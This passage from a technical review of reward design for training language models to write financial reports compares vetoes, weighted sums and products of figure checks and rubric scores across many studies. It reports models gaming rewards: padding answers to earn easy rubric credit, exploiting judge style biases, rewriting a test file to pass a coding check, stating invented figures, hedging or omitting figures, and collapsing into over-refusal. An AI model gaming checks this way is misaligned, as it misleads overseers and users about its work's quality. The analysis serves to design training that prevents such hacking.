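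Evidence from factual writing also supports this. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction with retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. On long answers, this binary reward reduced Qwen3-8B's share of wrong claims from 61.9% to 37.5%. A graded reward, based on the share of claims supported by the evidence, reduced it to 40.6%. The graded reward also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the binary reward left it at 53.9.

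The two rewards differed in more than partial credit, since one was based on contradictions and the other on supporting evidence. Chen and colleagues therefore also had the same verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10. The verifier gave certain styles higher ratings and the model exploited this, which suggests that graded scores can be easier to game.

In biographies, training with a binary reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped false claims. In a financial report, the model often can't leave claims out, because readers expect the report to state revenue and earnings. The result also depended on a penalty that kept the trained model close to the original. When that penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

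### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is the starting pass rate. Before training, Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on 51.4% of the AdvancedIF prompts. When a prompt has an even chance of success, all eight responses in a group fail only 0.4% of the time, so an all-or-nothing reward loses little signal.

A gate also passes fewer reports when it has more criteria. The AdvancedIF prompts have about 7.6 criteria on average, so a pass rate of 51.4% corresponds to a 91.6% chance of meeting each one, if they are independent. With the same chance of getting each figure right, a report with 20 figures would pass only 17% of the time, and in 22% of groups of eight reports, all eight would fail.

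However, these factors do not clearly explain the Ant Group result. Qwen3's starting score of 90.2 on FDD-ANT is possible only if GPT-4o graded at least three quarters of its answers as fully correct. At that pass rate, groups in which every answer fails should be rare. The training checker may have been stricter than GPT-4o, for instance about missing dates, but Yin and colleagues do not report the checker's pass rate.

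The final test could also favour one reward. AdvancedIF gives a partly correct response no points, while the Ant Group test gives it 60 out of 100. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trained three smaller models with both rewards and scored them on AdvancedIF by both the share of responses that met every criterion and the average share of criteria met.

| Model | Every criterion met, untrained | After all-or-nothing reward | After fractional reward | Share of criteria met, all-or-nothing | Share of criteria met, fractional |
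|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3 | 47.3 | 46.0 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 32.1 | 30.9 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

On the strict score, the all-or-nothing reward led by a little over a point for two models and trailed by one point for the third. On the share of criteria met, the two rewards gave almost equal results. The choice of test therefore explains part of the difference, but the effects here are small. A lower starting pass rate did not consistently favour partial credit, although even the lowest rate, 29.5%, was well above the 12% expected for a 20-figure report at *p* = 0.90.

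*Rubrics to Tokens* also describes a drawback of partial credit that it calls reward ambiguity. Two responses can meet completely different criteria and earn the same score, so the score doesn't indicate which behaviour to reinforce. The paper links this to unstable training of the Llama model under the fractional reward. With that reward, the model's score on IFEval, another instruction-following test, fell from 70.6% to 68.2%, while the all-or-nothing reward raised it to 76.2%. Figure accuracy is ambiguous in the same way, since a report with the wrong revenue and one with a minor figure wrong can both have *c* = 0.95.

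Coding allows a more controlled comparison because a program does the checking. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an all-or-nothing reward for passing every test with a graded reward for the share of tests passed. With the paper's main model, the graded reward did better early in training, but the final results were almost the same. The model solved 40.9% of problems on a single attempt with the graded reward and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. With Qwen3-4B, the graded reward did worse, at 44.2% against 46.4%.

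The graded reward did vary more, with at least three different values in 77.5% of the groups that had any signal. Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right, because a crude shortcut can pass most tests and a nearly correct program with one small bug can fail many. Updates from partly correct programs then push the model in conflicting directions and tend to cancel out.

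This argument applies less to financial figures. A report with 19 of 20 figures right usually needs one correction, plus updates to any figures calculated from the wrong one, and the rest can be used as they are. Partial credit should therefore track real progress better for figures than for tests.

In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that partial credit modestly improved scores in science and general reasoning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a weighted rubric reward gave an average score of 53.7, compared with 52.3 for a reward based only on the final answer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 43.6 and 42.9. Most groups had lacked useful learning signal under the final-answer reward.

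The reliability of partial credit also depends on whether a judge or a program awards it. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model to write research reports, using a judge that could initially mark each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied. Judges agreed less with one another and with human experts on "partially satisfied", so the developers removed half-credit and kept a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria. A program that counts correct figures avoids that disagreement.

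### Remedies for groups with equal rewards

A designer who wants a veto can use dynamic sampling, a common method that discards groups whose rewards are all equal, since they produce no signal, and generates new ones until the batch is full. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the model still has to write every discarded response. For reports with 20 figures and *p* = 0.80, it would write about 11 groups of eight, or 90 reports, for each group that training could use. Discarding groups also removes the hardest filings from training, because every report on them fails.

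Replacing the group average with another baseline calculated from the same group does not help, as *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out.

Another approach predicts which prompts will produce mixed results before the model writes anything. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, sorted mathematics problems into nine bins by how often the untrained model solved them in eight attempts. During training, the method sampled more often from the bins whose rewards currently varied most, and occasionally from the others. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% with random selection. Dynamic sampling needed 2.1 times as many responses to reach the same accuracy. Selecting problems once, before training, achieved half to two thirds of the gain over random selection.

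The initial sorting requires eight attempts at each of 37,970 problems, or about 304,000 responses, which is more than nine times the number generated in the largest training run. A team can reuse the results across runs, but this step would take a lot of computation for long financial reports. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) also chooses questions in advance and, in mathematics, used 29.6% fewer responses than dynamic sampling. Koyluoglu notes that no selection method helps with a prompt on which the model never succeeds.

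For financial reports, a designer could control difficulty directly by starting with prompts that require fewer figures, but early training would then not cover full reports. At *p* = 0.80, a report with five figures passes 33% of the time, and all eight reports fail in 4% of groups, compared with 91% for reports with 20 figures.

Larger groups also help, but only when the pass rate is reasonable. For every report to fail in fewer than 10% of groups, each group needs 6 reports at *p* = 0.95, 18 at *p* = 0.90 and 199 at *p* = 0.80.

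Trainers can also add a better response to the group. Bi and colleagues had the model revise its best response using a list of the criteria it had failed, then included the revision as the eighth response. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 53.7 to 55.8. For financial reports, the list could include the figures that did not match the filing. The method needs care, because two other ways of adding guided or outside responses made training unstable and lowered the average to about 50.5.

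Training can begin with partial credit and switch to a gate later. Li and colleagues tried this in coding by rewarding the share of tests passed for the first 256 of 768 steps and only complete success after that. The model solved 40.6% of problems on a single attempt, the same share as when it was trained on complete success throughout. It could already solve many of the problems, so the experiment leaves open whether switching would help a model whose reports almost never pass.

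## Can persuasive reasoning make up for a wrong figure?

A wrong figure lowers a report's reward, but a higher rubric score can sometimes make up the loss. If a small rise in the rubric score is enough, a slightly better analysis cancels the error, and so does an analysis that only looks better to the judge.

### The price of one error

In an additive reward with a graded check, one wrong figure among *n* lowers figure accuracy by 1/*n* and the reward by *w*/*n*. A rise of Δ*q* in the rubric score adds (1 − *w*) × Δ*q*. The gain equals the loss when:

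> Δ*q* = *w* ÷ (*n* × (1 − *w*))

With *w* = 0.3 and 20 figures, the price is 0.021. If the sum uses the pass/fail verdict instead, the first wrong figure costs the full weight *w*, however many figures the report states:

> Δ*q* = *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

At *w* = 0.3 this price is 0.43.

| Weight on figures (*w*) | Price of one error in 20, graded check | Price of failing, pass/fail check |
|---|---|---|
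| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.021 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.117 | 2.33 (out of reach) |
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 9.00 (out of reach) |

The rubric score can rise by at most 1, so it cannot make up for a wrong figure that would require a larger rise. With a pass/fail check, this happens when the check's weight *w* is above 0.5, but with a graded check and 20 figures, a higher rubric score can still make up for a single error until *w* exceeds about 0.95.

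The rubric gain needed to offset one wrong figure, 0.021, is small compared with the steps in which rubric scores move. In a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, meeting one more criterion adds 0.05, which offsets two wrong figures. In the four-report example, C's rubric score is 0.2 higher than A's, which is enough to offset nine wrong figures, and C has only eight. The gain needed also falls as reports get longer, since each of 40 figures counts half as much as each of 20.

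Under a veto, a report that fails the figure check earns zero whatever its rubric score, so persuasive reasoning cannot make up for a wrong figure, and the designer has no weight to set. This holds only if the veto applies to the whole reward. If a designer adds up to 0.2 for presentation regardless of the check, a well-presented report with wrong figures can outrank a passing report that earns less than 0.2 in total. Capping a failing report's reward instead of setting it to zero creates a similar problem. With a cap of 0.3, a failing report persuasive enough to reach the cap outranks any passing report with a rubric score below 0.3.

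Under the product reward, the price depends on the report. If *m* of the report's figures are right, one more error changes the reward from (*m*/*n*) × *q* to ((*m* − 1)/*n*) × (*q* + Δ*q*). These are equal when:

> Δ*q* = *q* ÷ (*m* − 1)

Under the product, a report with 20 right figures out of 20 and a rubric score of 0.60, like A, must raise its rubric score by 0.032 to make up for one wrong figure. A report with 12 right figures and a rubric score of 0.80 must raise it by 0.073 to make up for one more. A single error is still easy to offset, but each additional error requires a larger increase. To match A's reward, a report with eight wrong figures out of 20 needs a rubric score of 0.77 under the graded sum and a perfect 1.00 under the product.

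### When compensation is worth learning

If a small gain in rubric score can make up for a wrong figure, that matters only when the model finds the gain easier to achieve than the right figure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, argues that this is often the case. In a weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward however hard it is to meet, so a model that maximises its expected reward has reason to meet the easy ones. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can add no more than a reminder to drink water. In a financial report, the model may find it easier to add a paragraph on competitive risks than to pick the right column from a table of restated revenue.

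Some judges also give credit for the wrong figure itself. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on long research reports, describes a report that had no references but contained precise numbers, such as a 60.82% cut in power use. Google's Gemini, used as the judge, noted that the report's citations might be fictional but still rewarded it for being specific. With such a judge, an invented figure can raise the rubric score while it lowers figure accuracy, and at *w* = 0.3 the rubric score needs to rise by only 0.021 to offset that loss.

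The outcome also depends on what varies within a group. If all eight reports misread the same figure and make no other errors, they have the same figure accuracy, so the rubric scores alone determine the advantages, even at *w* = 0.9. Training then makes the most persuasive of the eight wrong reports more likely. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which analyses weighted sums under GRPO, finds that the winning behaviour depends on success rates and the starting model as well as the ratio of the weights.

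### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also provides the most controlled evidence on compensation. Its researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to answer health questions, with rubrics of about 30 criteria each. In the main comparisons, they kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how the judge's verdicts were converted into a reward. They trained each version three times.

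They then used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to measure coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points an answer earns on detailed criteria for that question, the kind of score that training optimises. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising doctors wrote and that training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The model wrote about four times as much after training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it produced 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in long text.

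The study's own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding what to do next. An answer earns credit for a dimension only if it meets all the criteria in that dimension and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric therefore acts as a gate within each dimension, then combines the credits across dimensions in a weighted sum.

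| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
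| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. Cutting answer length by 42% recovered about one point, so length was not the main cause of the loss.

The result for new weights is the most relevant to figure checks. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness did not improve. Tripling a weight roughly triples the credit lost by missing that criterion, but the model can still make up the loss on the many other criteria. A designer who raises *w* from 0.1 to 0.3 could likewise see no improvement.

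A hard gate was not essential, though. The partial-credit version, which scored each dimension from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail, did about as well on both measures. So did a single overall score from the judge, which involves no gate. The researchers conclude only that the harm comes from scoring each criterion separately and summing the scores. For figures, this result supports a product reward as much as a veto.

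The single-dimension version merged the whole checklist into one description that an answer either met or failed. It matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, and in about two thirds of its groups all the answers earned the same reward. A strict veto on a long list of figures should lose training signal in the same way.

Before training the model, the researchers measured the incentive by editing its answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice removed only 0.9, so an answer with both edits could score higher than the original. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points.

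Grouping has this effect because it makes the value of meeting one criterion depend on the others. If criteria are met independently, making one more likely to be met raises the expected credit in proportion to the chance that all the others in its dimension are met. With three others, that chance is 0.125 if each is met half the time and 0.73 if each is met 90% of the time. A veto on figures likewise makes the value of better analysis depend on whether the figures pass. When 12% of reports pass, better analysis adds 12% as much expected reward as it would if every report passed. In a sum with *w* = 0.3, it adds 70% as much whatever the pass rate. The veto therefore encourages the model to get the figures right first, but it also slows improvement in the analysis.

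Several features of the study limit how far it applies to financial reports. A judge scored every criterion, and appropriateness measures whether advice suits the user, not whether its facts are right. ProRubric also stayed well below the untrained model on appropriateness, partly because the model could still earn more by adding material across dimensions. Adding one criterion that required the model to answer the question and stay in scope also raised the weighted sum's appropriateness to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did.

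The pattern also varied by subject. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a specific quantity, naming an item earned nothing, and grouping the original criteria recovered little of the lost appropriateness. In creative and professional writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. Compensation did the most harm where the rubric gave easy credit for mentioning things. Many rubrics for financial analysis contain criteria like this, such as "discusses liquidity risk".

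### More complete answers with more errors

Factual accuracy itself fell in an earlier study from Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with weighted rubric rewards in medicine and science. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the trained and untrained versions, judging them with and without the rubric.

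In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the three models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when they didn't. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the two assessments differ.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
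| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Criteria that required the judge to verify correctness had 3.6% of the weight. If those criteria are treated as one pass/fail check, an answer that fails it loses only 0.037.

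Giving the correctness criteria more weight might not have been enough, because the trained model's score on them rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, while its rating for factual correctness fell. Asking a judge to confirm that an answer contains no errors evidently works less well than looking up each fact. The training judges also tended to give full credit for a compound criterion when an answer met only part of it, which accounted for about a third of the credits that all three reference models rejected. A judge could make the same mistake with a financial criterion such as "states the change in operating margin and explains it", by giving credit for both parts because the explanation is fluent.

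The number of errors rose with the length of the answers, which nearly tripled. As answers to a given prompt met more of the content criteria, they made more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the share of incorrect claims hardly changed. A figure check that uses the share of correct figures could miss this kind of decline. A report that grows from 20 figures with one error to 60 figures with three still has *c* = 0.95. A penalty based on the number of errors, like the one Ant Group used for financial questions, would reflect the increase.

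This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and, unlike *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, did not test another way of combining the criteria.

### Sums and products in other tasks

Neither of the medical studies used a program to check answers. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) did, and they compared adding the program's verdict to a softer score with multiplying the two. The softer score was an estimate of how likely an answer was to be one of a set of example answers. It came from a discriminator, a model that learns to tell those examples from the trained model's own answers.

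In the first task, the model repaired faulty Python programs. Unit tests checked each repair, and the discriminator gave higher scores to small edits like those human programmers make. Adding the two scores and multiplying them gave similar results. Damani and colleagues explain that the two goals did not conflict, because edits close to the original code look more human and the discriminator rewarded them steadily under both rules.

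The second task was an arithmetic puzzle called countdown, with a deliberate loophole. The model returned its solution together with the file that tested it, so it could pass the program's check by rewriting the test. The sum still gave credit for passing a rewritten test, whereas the product fell towards zero once the discriminator detected the cheating. With the product, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model rarely cheated. The sum did much worse, but Damani and colleagues show its result only as a curve.

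Here the softer score ruled out the program, which is the reverse of a figure gate. The financial equivalent would be a report that copies 20 correct figures without discussing them. With *w* = 0.3, it gets 0.3 from an additive reward even if its rubric score is zero, but nothing from a product. Multiplication stops either score from compensating for the other, and the two coding tasks suggest that this matters most when one score is easy to raise in ways that lower the other.

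Two smaller comparisons also favour multiplication. In *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trained models to reason about images and text, multiplying scores beat adding them on all three benchmarks, by 2.3 to 3.3 points. In *Trust Your Memory* (2026), which trained an assistant for smart homes, replacing a veto-style product with a sum reduced overall accuracy by 4.62%. The product was the proposed method in both papers, so the sums may have had less tuning.

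The form of the gate can also matter. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) combined a task score with a reward for brevity. When the task score was continuous instead of pass/fail, gating with a fixed threshold made answers too short and did worse than multiplying the two. A pass mark on figure accuracy, such as 95%, is a threshold of this kind.

### The nearest evidence from finance

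No published experiment appears to have trained the same model twice to write financial reports, once with the figure check as a gate and once with it as a weighted criterion. Two studies in finance compare additive and multiplicative rewards, but for other kinds of output.

The closer one is in *ToolRLA*, where Liu (2026) trained an assistant for investment advisers. The assistant answers questions by calling software tools that return portfolios, fund profiles and market data. Its correctness score multiplies three parts: whether the tool names exist (0 or 1), the share of the required tools it called, and the accuracy of the inputs it gave them. Adding the parts instead raised the tool error rate from 15% to 22% and lowered task completion by 8 percentage points. Liu says the model had learned to make up for wrong tools with accurate inputs.

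The result comes from one author's internal test of 500 queries. Tool calls also suit multiplication especially well, because accurate inputs are useless in a call to the wrong tool. But in a financial report, a discussion of cash flow can keep most of its value even when the earnings figure elsewhere is wrong.

ToolRLA also shows that adding scores together can prevent other strengths from making up for a violation if the deduction is large enough. An answer that breaks financial regulations loses 10 points, while the other parts of the reward add up to at most 3, so it scores at most −7 and ranks below every compliant answer. Like DeepFinance's tool-call penalty, the deduction still leaves better rule-breaking answers with higher scores than worse ones. A deduction of 5 would also rank every violation last, but Liu found it insufficient, so the size of a penalty can affect training even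 when the ranking stays the same.

The other study is by Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, who trained Qwen3-8B to choose Chinese stocks from daily news and explain each choice. One part of the reward, *r*, is the portfolio's return over the next ten trading days relative to the market. The other, *s*, is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for consistency between the evidence, the reasoning and the decision. Sun and colleagues compared two ways of combining them:

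> additive: *r* + 2*s*
>
> multiplicative: *r* × (0.5 + *s*) after a gain, *r* × (2 − *s*) after a loss

For a return term of 4, the additive reward ranges from 4 with the worst reasoning to 6 with the best, and the multiplicative reward ranges from 2 to 6. For a return term of −4, the additive reward ranges from −4 to −2 and the multiplicative reward from −8 to −4. Good reasoning adds a fixed amount to the additive reward, while the amount it adds to the multiplicative reward grows with the size of the gain or loss. Neither is a gate, since a large gain with poor reasoning can earn a higher reward than a small gain with good reasoning.

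The model was trained only on Chinese data and tested on both the Chinese and US markets from July to October 2025. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training reward | Return, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Hallucination rate, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.60% | 1.90% | 16.90% | 6.86% |
| Market return only | 37.62% | 22.54% | 12.63% | 14.05% |
| Additive | 39.38% | 0.39% | 11.40% | 9.19% |
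| Multiplicative | 37.76% | 0.12% | 15.34% | 7.99% |

Training on returns alone did not reward the model for explaining its choices truthfully, and on the Chinese market its hallucination rate rose from 1.90% to 22.54%. Combining returns with a reasoning score brought the rate below 0.4%, whether the two were added or multiplied. Including the reasoning score made far more difference than the choice between adding and multiplying.

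In the US test, the multiplicative reward led to a higher return and fewer hallucinations than the additive one. The gap in returns was 3.9 percentage points, smaller than the 4.3-point standard deviation of the multiplicative version's return. The untrained model also beat both versions on the US market, so the advantage is tentative.

The study provides even less evidence about figure checks, because its reward combines the judge's score with market return. Sun and colleagues use the judge to filter out noise, since a return can be high through luck. In a financial report, by contrast, a match with a filing is usually more reliable than the judge's opinion.

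One of their tests does apply to product rewards. A plain product, *r* × *s*, led the model to give worse reasoning for losing choices, because a lower *s* brought the negative reward closer to zero. Average consistency was 0.71 after gains and 0.58 after losses. A product can likewise favor wrong figures if penalties push the analysis score below zero. At an analysis score of −0.3, a report with every figure right would earn −0.3 and one with half of them wrong would earn −0.15, so errors would raise the reward. Damani and colleagues also conclude, by algebra, that the softer score must stay positive. A designer can avoid the problem by keeping both factors at zero or above and subtracting any penalties after multiplying.

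### Statements that a gate leaves to the judge

A gate acts only on statements that the program can compare with trusted data, so it leaves most causal claims and forecasts to the judge. The program can recalculate a forecast from the report's assumed growth rate, but it has no correct value to compare that rate with.

When every report in a group passes the figure check, all five reward rules give the same advantages after division by the standard deviation. The veto, the cap and the product each reduce to the rubric score, and the two sums reduce to a constant plus a fixed share of it. A gate therefore gives the model no more incentive than a sum to improve its forecasts and explanations. As the model's figures improve and more groups pass, the judge's scores determine a growing share of the comparisons.

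Suppose two reports have all 20 figures right. The first attributes a fall in margins to a price war and predicts a recovery within a year. The second states that the filing does not separate the effects of prices and costs. If the filing supports only the second, a judge biased towards definite answers will still give the first a higher rubric score, and training will reinforce that kind of report under any of the five rules.

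*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests judges and rubrics on questions where the evidence does not support a definite answer. In one case, an answer giving a probability of exactly 0.0% earned 64 more rubric points than the honest answer. A check against trusted data could not correct such a number if the data had no value to compare it with.

The Intuit study gives a reason to doubt that a judge can recognise good forward-looking advice. Ben Shoham and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and also tested its recommendations to businesses. It ranked third of six models on the rubric scores it gave as judge, but last on estimated profit, with a slightly negative estimate. All the models had to ground their advice in the business's records, so the weakness was probably in the choice of action more than in the numbers.

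A reward can be designed so that passing a check doesn't count as proof of the analysis. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for banking tasks, links program checks to some of the criteria that a judge scores. If a check fails, its criterion fails too, and if that criterion is mandatory, the whole reward becomes zero. When a check passes, the judge must still find that the answer meets the criterion.

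In an example from Liu, an adviser asked whether a client had made any large withdrawals. The assistant correctly reported one of $500,000, then added that the client might be losing confidence in the market and suggested monitoring her emotional state. The answer passed the keyword check for prohibited advice, but nothing in the client's records supported the inference. Liu addressed such statements in a separate stage of training, using 2,038 pairs of answers that compliance officers had compared.

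## Does either design teach a model to leave figures out?

A model can pass the figure check by stating fewer figures. In the four-report example, D states only five figures, yet under a veto it outranks B, which has 19 right and one wrong. Training on that group makes the model more likely to write reports with few figures, like D.

### When a figure is worth stating

Suppose the model could add one more figure to a report. The figure has a probability *p* of being right, and stating it would raise the rubric score from *q* to *q* + *d*. If *V* is the chance that all the other figures are right, a veto gives these expected rewards:

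> without the figure = *V* × *q*
>
> with the figure = *V* × *p* × (*q* + *d*)

Stating the figure pays only if:

> *d* ÷ *q* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, *d* must exceed 0.067. Meeting one of 20 equally weighted criteria adds only 0.05, so a figure that the model gets right nine times in ten is not worth stating, even if it earns a whole criterion by itself.

In an additive reward with a graded check, a report with *n* figures and accuracy *c* changes by:

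> expected change = *w* × (*p* − *c*) ÷ (*n* + 1) + (1 − *w*) × *d*

With *w* = 0.3, *n* = 19, *c* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.9, the first term is −0.00075, so *d* only has to exceed about 0.001. If the figure is more reliable than the report's average figure, adding it raises the reward even when it contributes nothing to the analysis.

The table gives the smallest useful *d* for several rules, with the same settings. The pass/fail column assumes that the other figures are right.

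| Chance that the figure is right (*p*) | Veto | Cap at 0.3 | Additive, pass/fail | Additive, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.086 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.214 | 0.010 |

A veto requires the model to be so sure of each figure because one wrong figure loses the whole rubric score. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar risk explicit for short answers. Its reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected reward only when the model's confidence exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ). The designer chooses λ, perhaps 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A veto in effect sets λ to *q* ÷ *d*, the rubric score divided by what the figure adds. For a figure that adds 0.03 to a rubric score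 of 0.60, λ is 20 and the model needs to be 95% sure. At a rubric score of 0.90 it needs to be 97% sure, so better analysis makes a model more cautious about figures.

The same comparison works for whole reports, such as a full report with 20 figures and *q* = 0.60 and a thin one with five figures and *q* = 0.45. Under a veto, the full report earns more on average only if *p*¹⁵ exceeds 0.75, which requires *p* above 0.981. Under the graded sum, both reports have the same expected figure accuracy, and the full one earns 0.105 more on average whatever *p* is.

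Current models fall on both sides of that threshold. *AnalysisBank* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the factual precision of generated financial reports. GPT-5.1 reached 98.5% to 99.3% on reports about earnings calls, but 94.8% to 95.9% on daily market reports. If its figures are about as reliable as its claims overall, a veto would favour earnings-call reports with many figures and market reports with few.

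Ambitious analysis can carry the same risk. Giving Qwen3-8B analytical patterns taken from expert reports raised the share of claims offering new insight from 6.6% to 18.0% on earnings calls, but lowered factual precision from 94.9% to 89.8%. At those rates, the chance that a report with 20 independent claims has no errors would fall from 35% to 12%, and under a veto the rubric score would have to triple to keep the expected reward the same. On market reports the same method improved both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

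### What happened to detail in training

Most experiments that measure omission use general factual writing, where the model answers from memory. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested an all-or-nothing reward that cut the number of claims in biographies by more than half but kept nearly all the correct ones. The reward also gave full credit for admitting ignorance. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess, its accuracy was almost the same as before training, so it had become more selective without losing knowledge.

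That reward had no term for quality, so *d* in the derivation above is zero and no uncertain claim is worth stating. The penalty for moving away from the original model kept the answers informative once the researchers raised its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.003. Multiplying a rubric score by a veto gives the model another reason to keep useful content, though perhaps not a strong enough one.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with a graded one using F1, a measure that penalises omission. F1 is the harmonic mean of two ratios: the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, and the number of supported claims divided by the number expected, with the second ratio capped at 1. The table gives averages over five sets of questions, and its last column covers a method that teaches models to abstain.

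| Model | Untrained | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward | Abstention method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 24.2 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points on this measure. If the all-or-nothing reward made models leave out more, the extra precision offset the omissions. The abstention method lost 23 to 37 points, which shows how much indiscriminate omission lowers the score.

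Rewarding a model directly for abstaining can make it refuse too often. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five training methods, including KnowRL, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. KnowRL's correctness reward is +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than two thirds sure. Every run that used the published learning rate, or skipped a preliminary stage of supervised training, collapsed into refusals.

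The results for FAITH, another of the five methods, show why accuracy alone cannot reveal omission. The model trained with FAITH wrote biographies containing 0.6 claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. It had the highest precision of all the models tested, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, but its recall was only 0.019. Amatya and colleagues attribute the model's one-word answers to short training examples and a reward that accepted such answers.

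### Vague, rounded and hedged figures

A model can also keep a statement but omit the figure that the program checks or make it less precise. If revenue was $4.13 billion, "revenue rose strongly" contains no figure for the program to check. "About $4 billion" passes if the check tolerates a 5% difference, and "more than $1 billion" is true but nearly useless. The judge may object to such wording, but only if the rubric asks for precise figures.

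Graded rewards seem especially prone to this in general writing. Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were supported, and found that it drifted towards trivially true, high-level statements. Each such statement raises the share but would add nothing under an all-or-nothing reward.

Hedging is harder to handle, because a good report should separate forecasts from facts. If the check exempts anything marked as an estimate, the model can write "revenue was probably around $4.6 billion" about a figure that the filing states exactly. A hedge also isn't good evidence that the model was unsure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance.

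*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, limits hedging without banning it. Each caption can include some uncertain phrases without penalty, and longer captions can include more. Each phrase beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it to about 61% of its original value. For financial reports, a simpler rule would refuse the exemption for any figure that appears in the filing.

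### Making omission cost something

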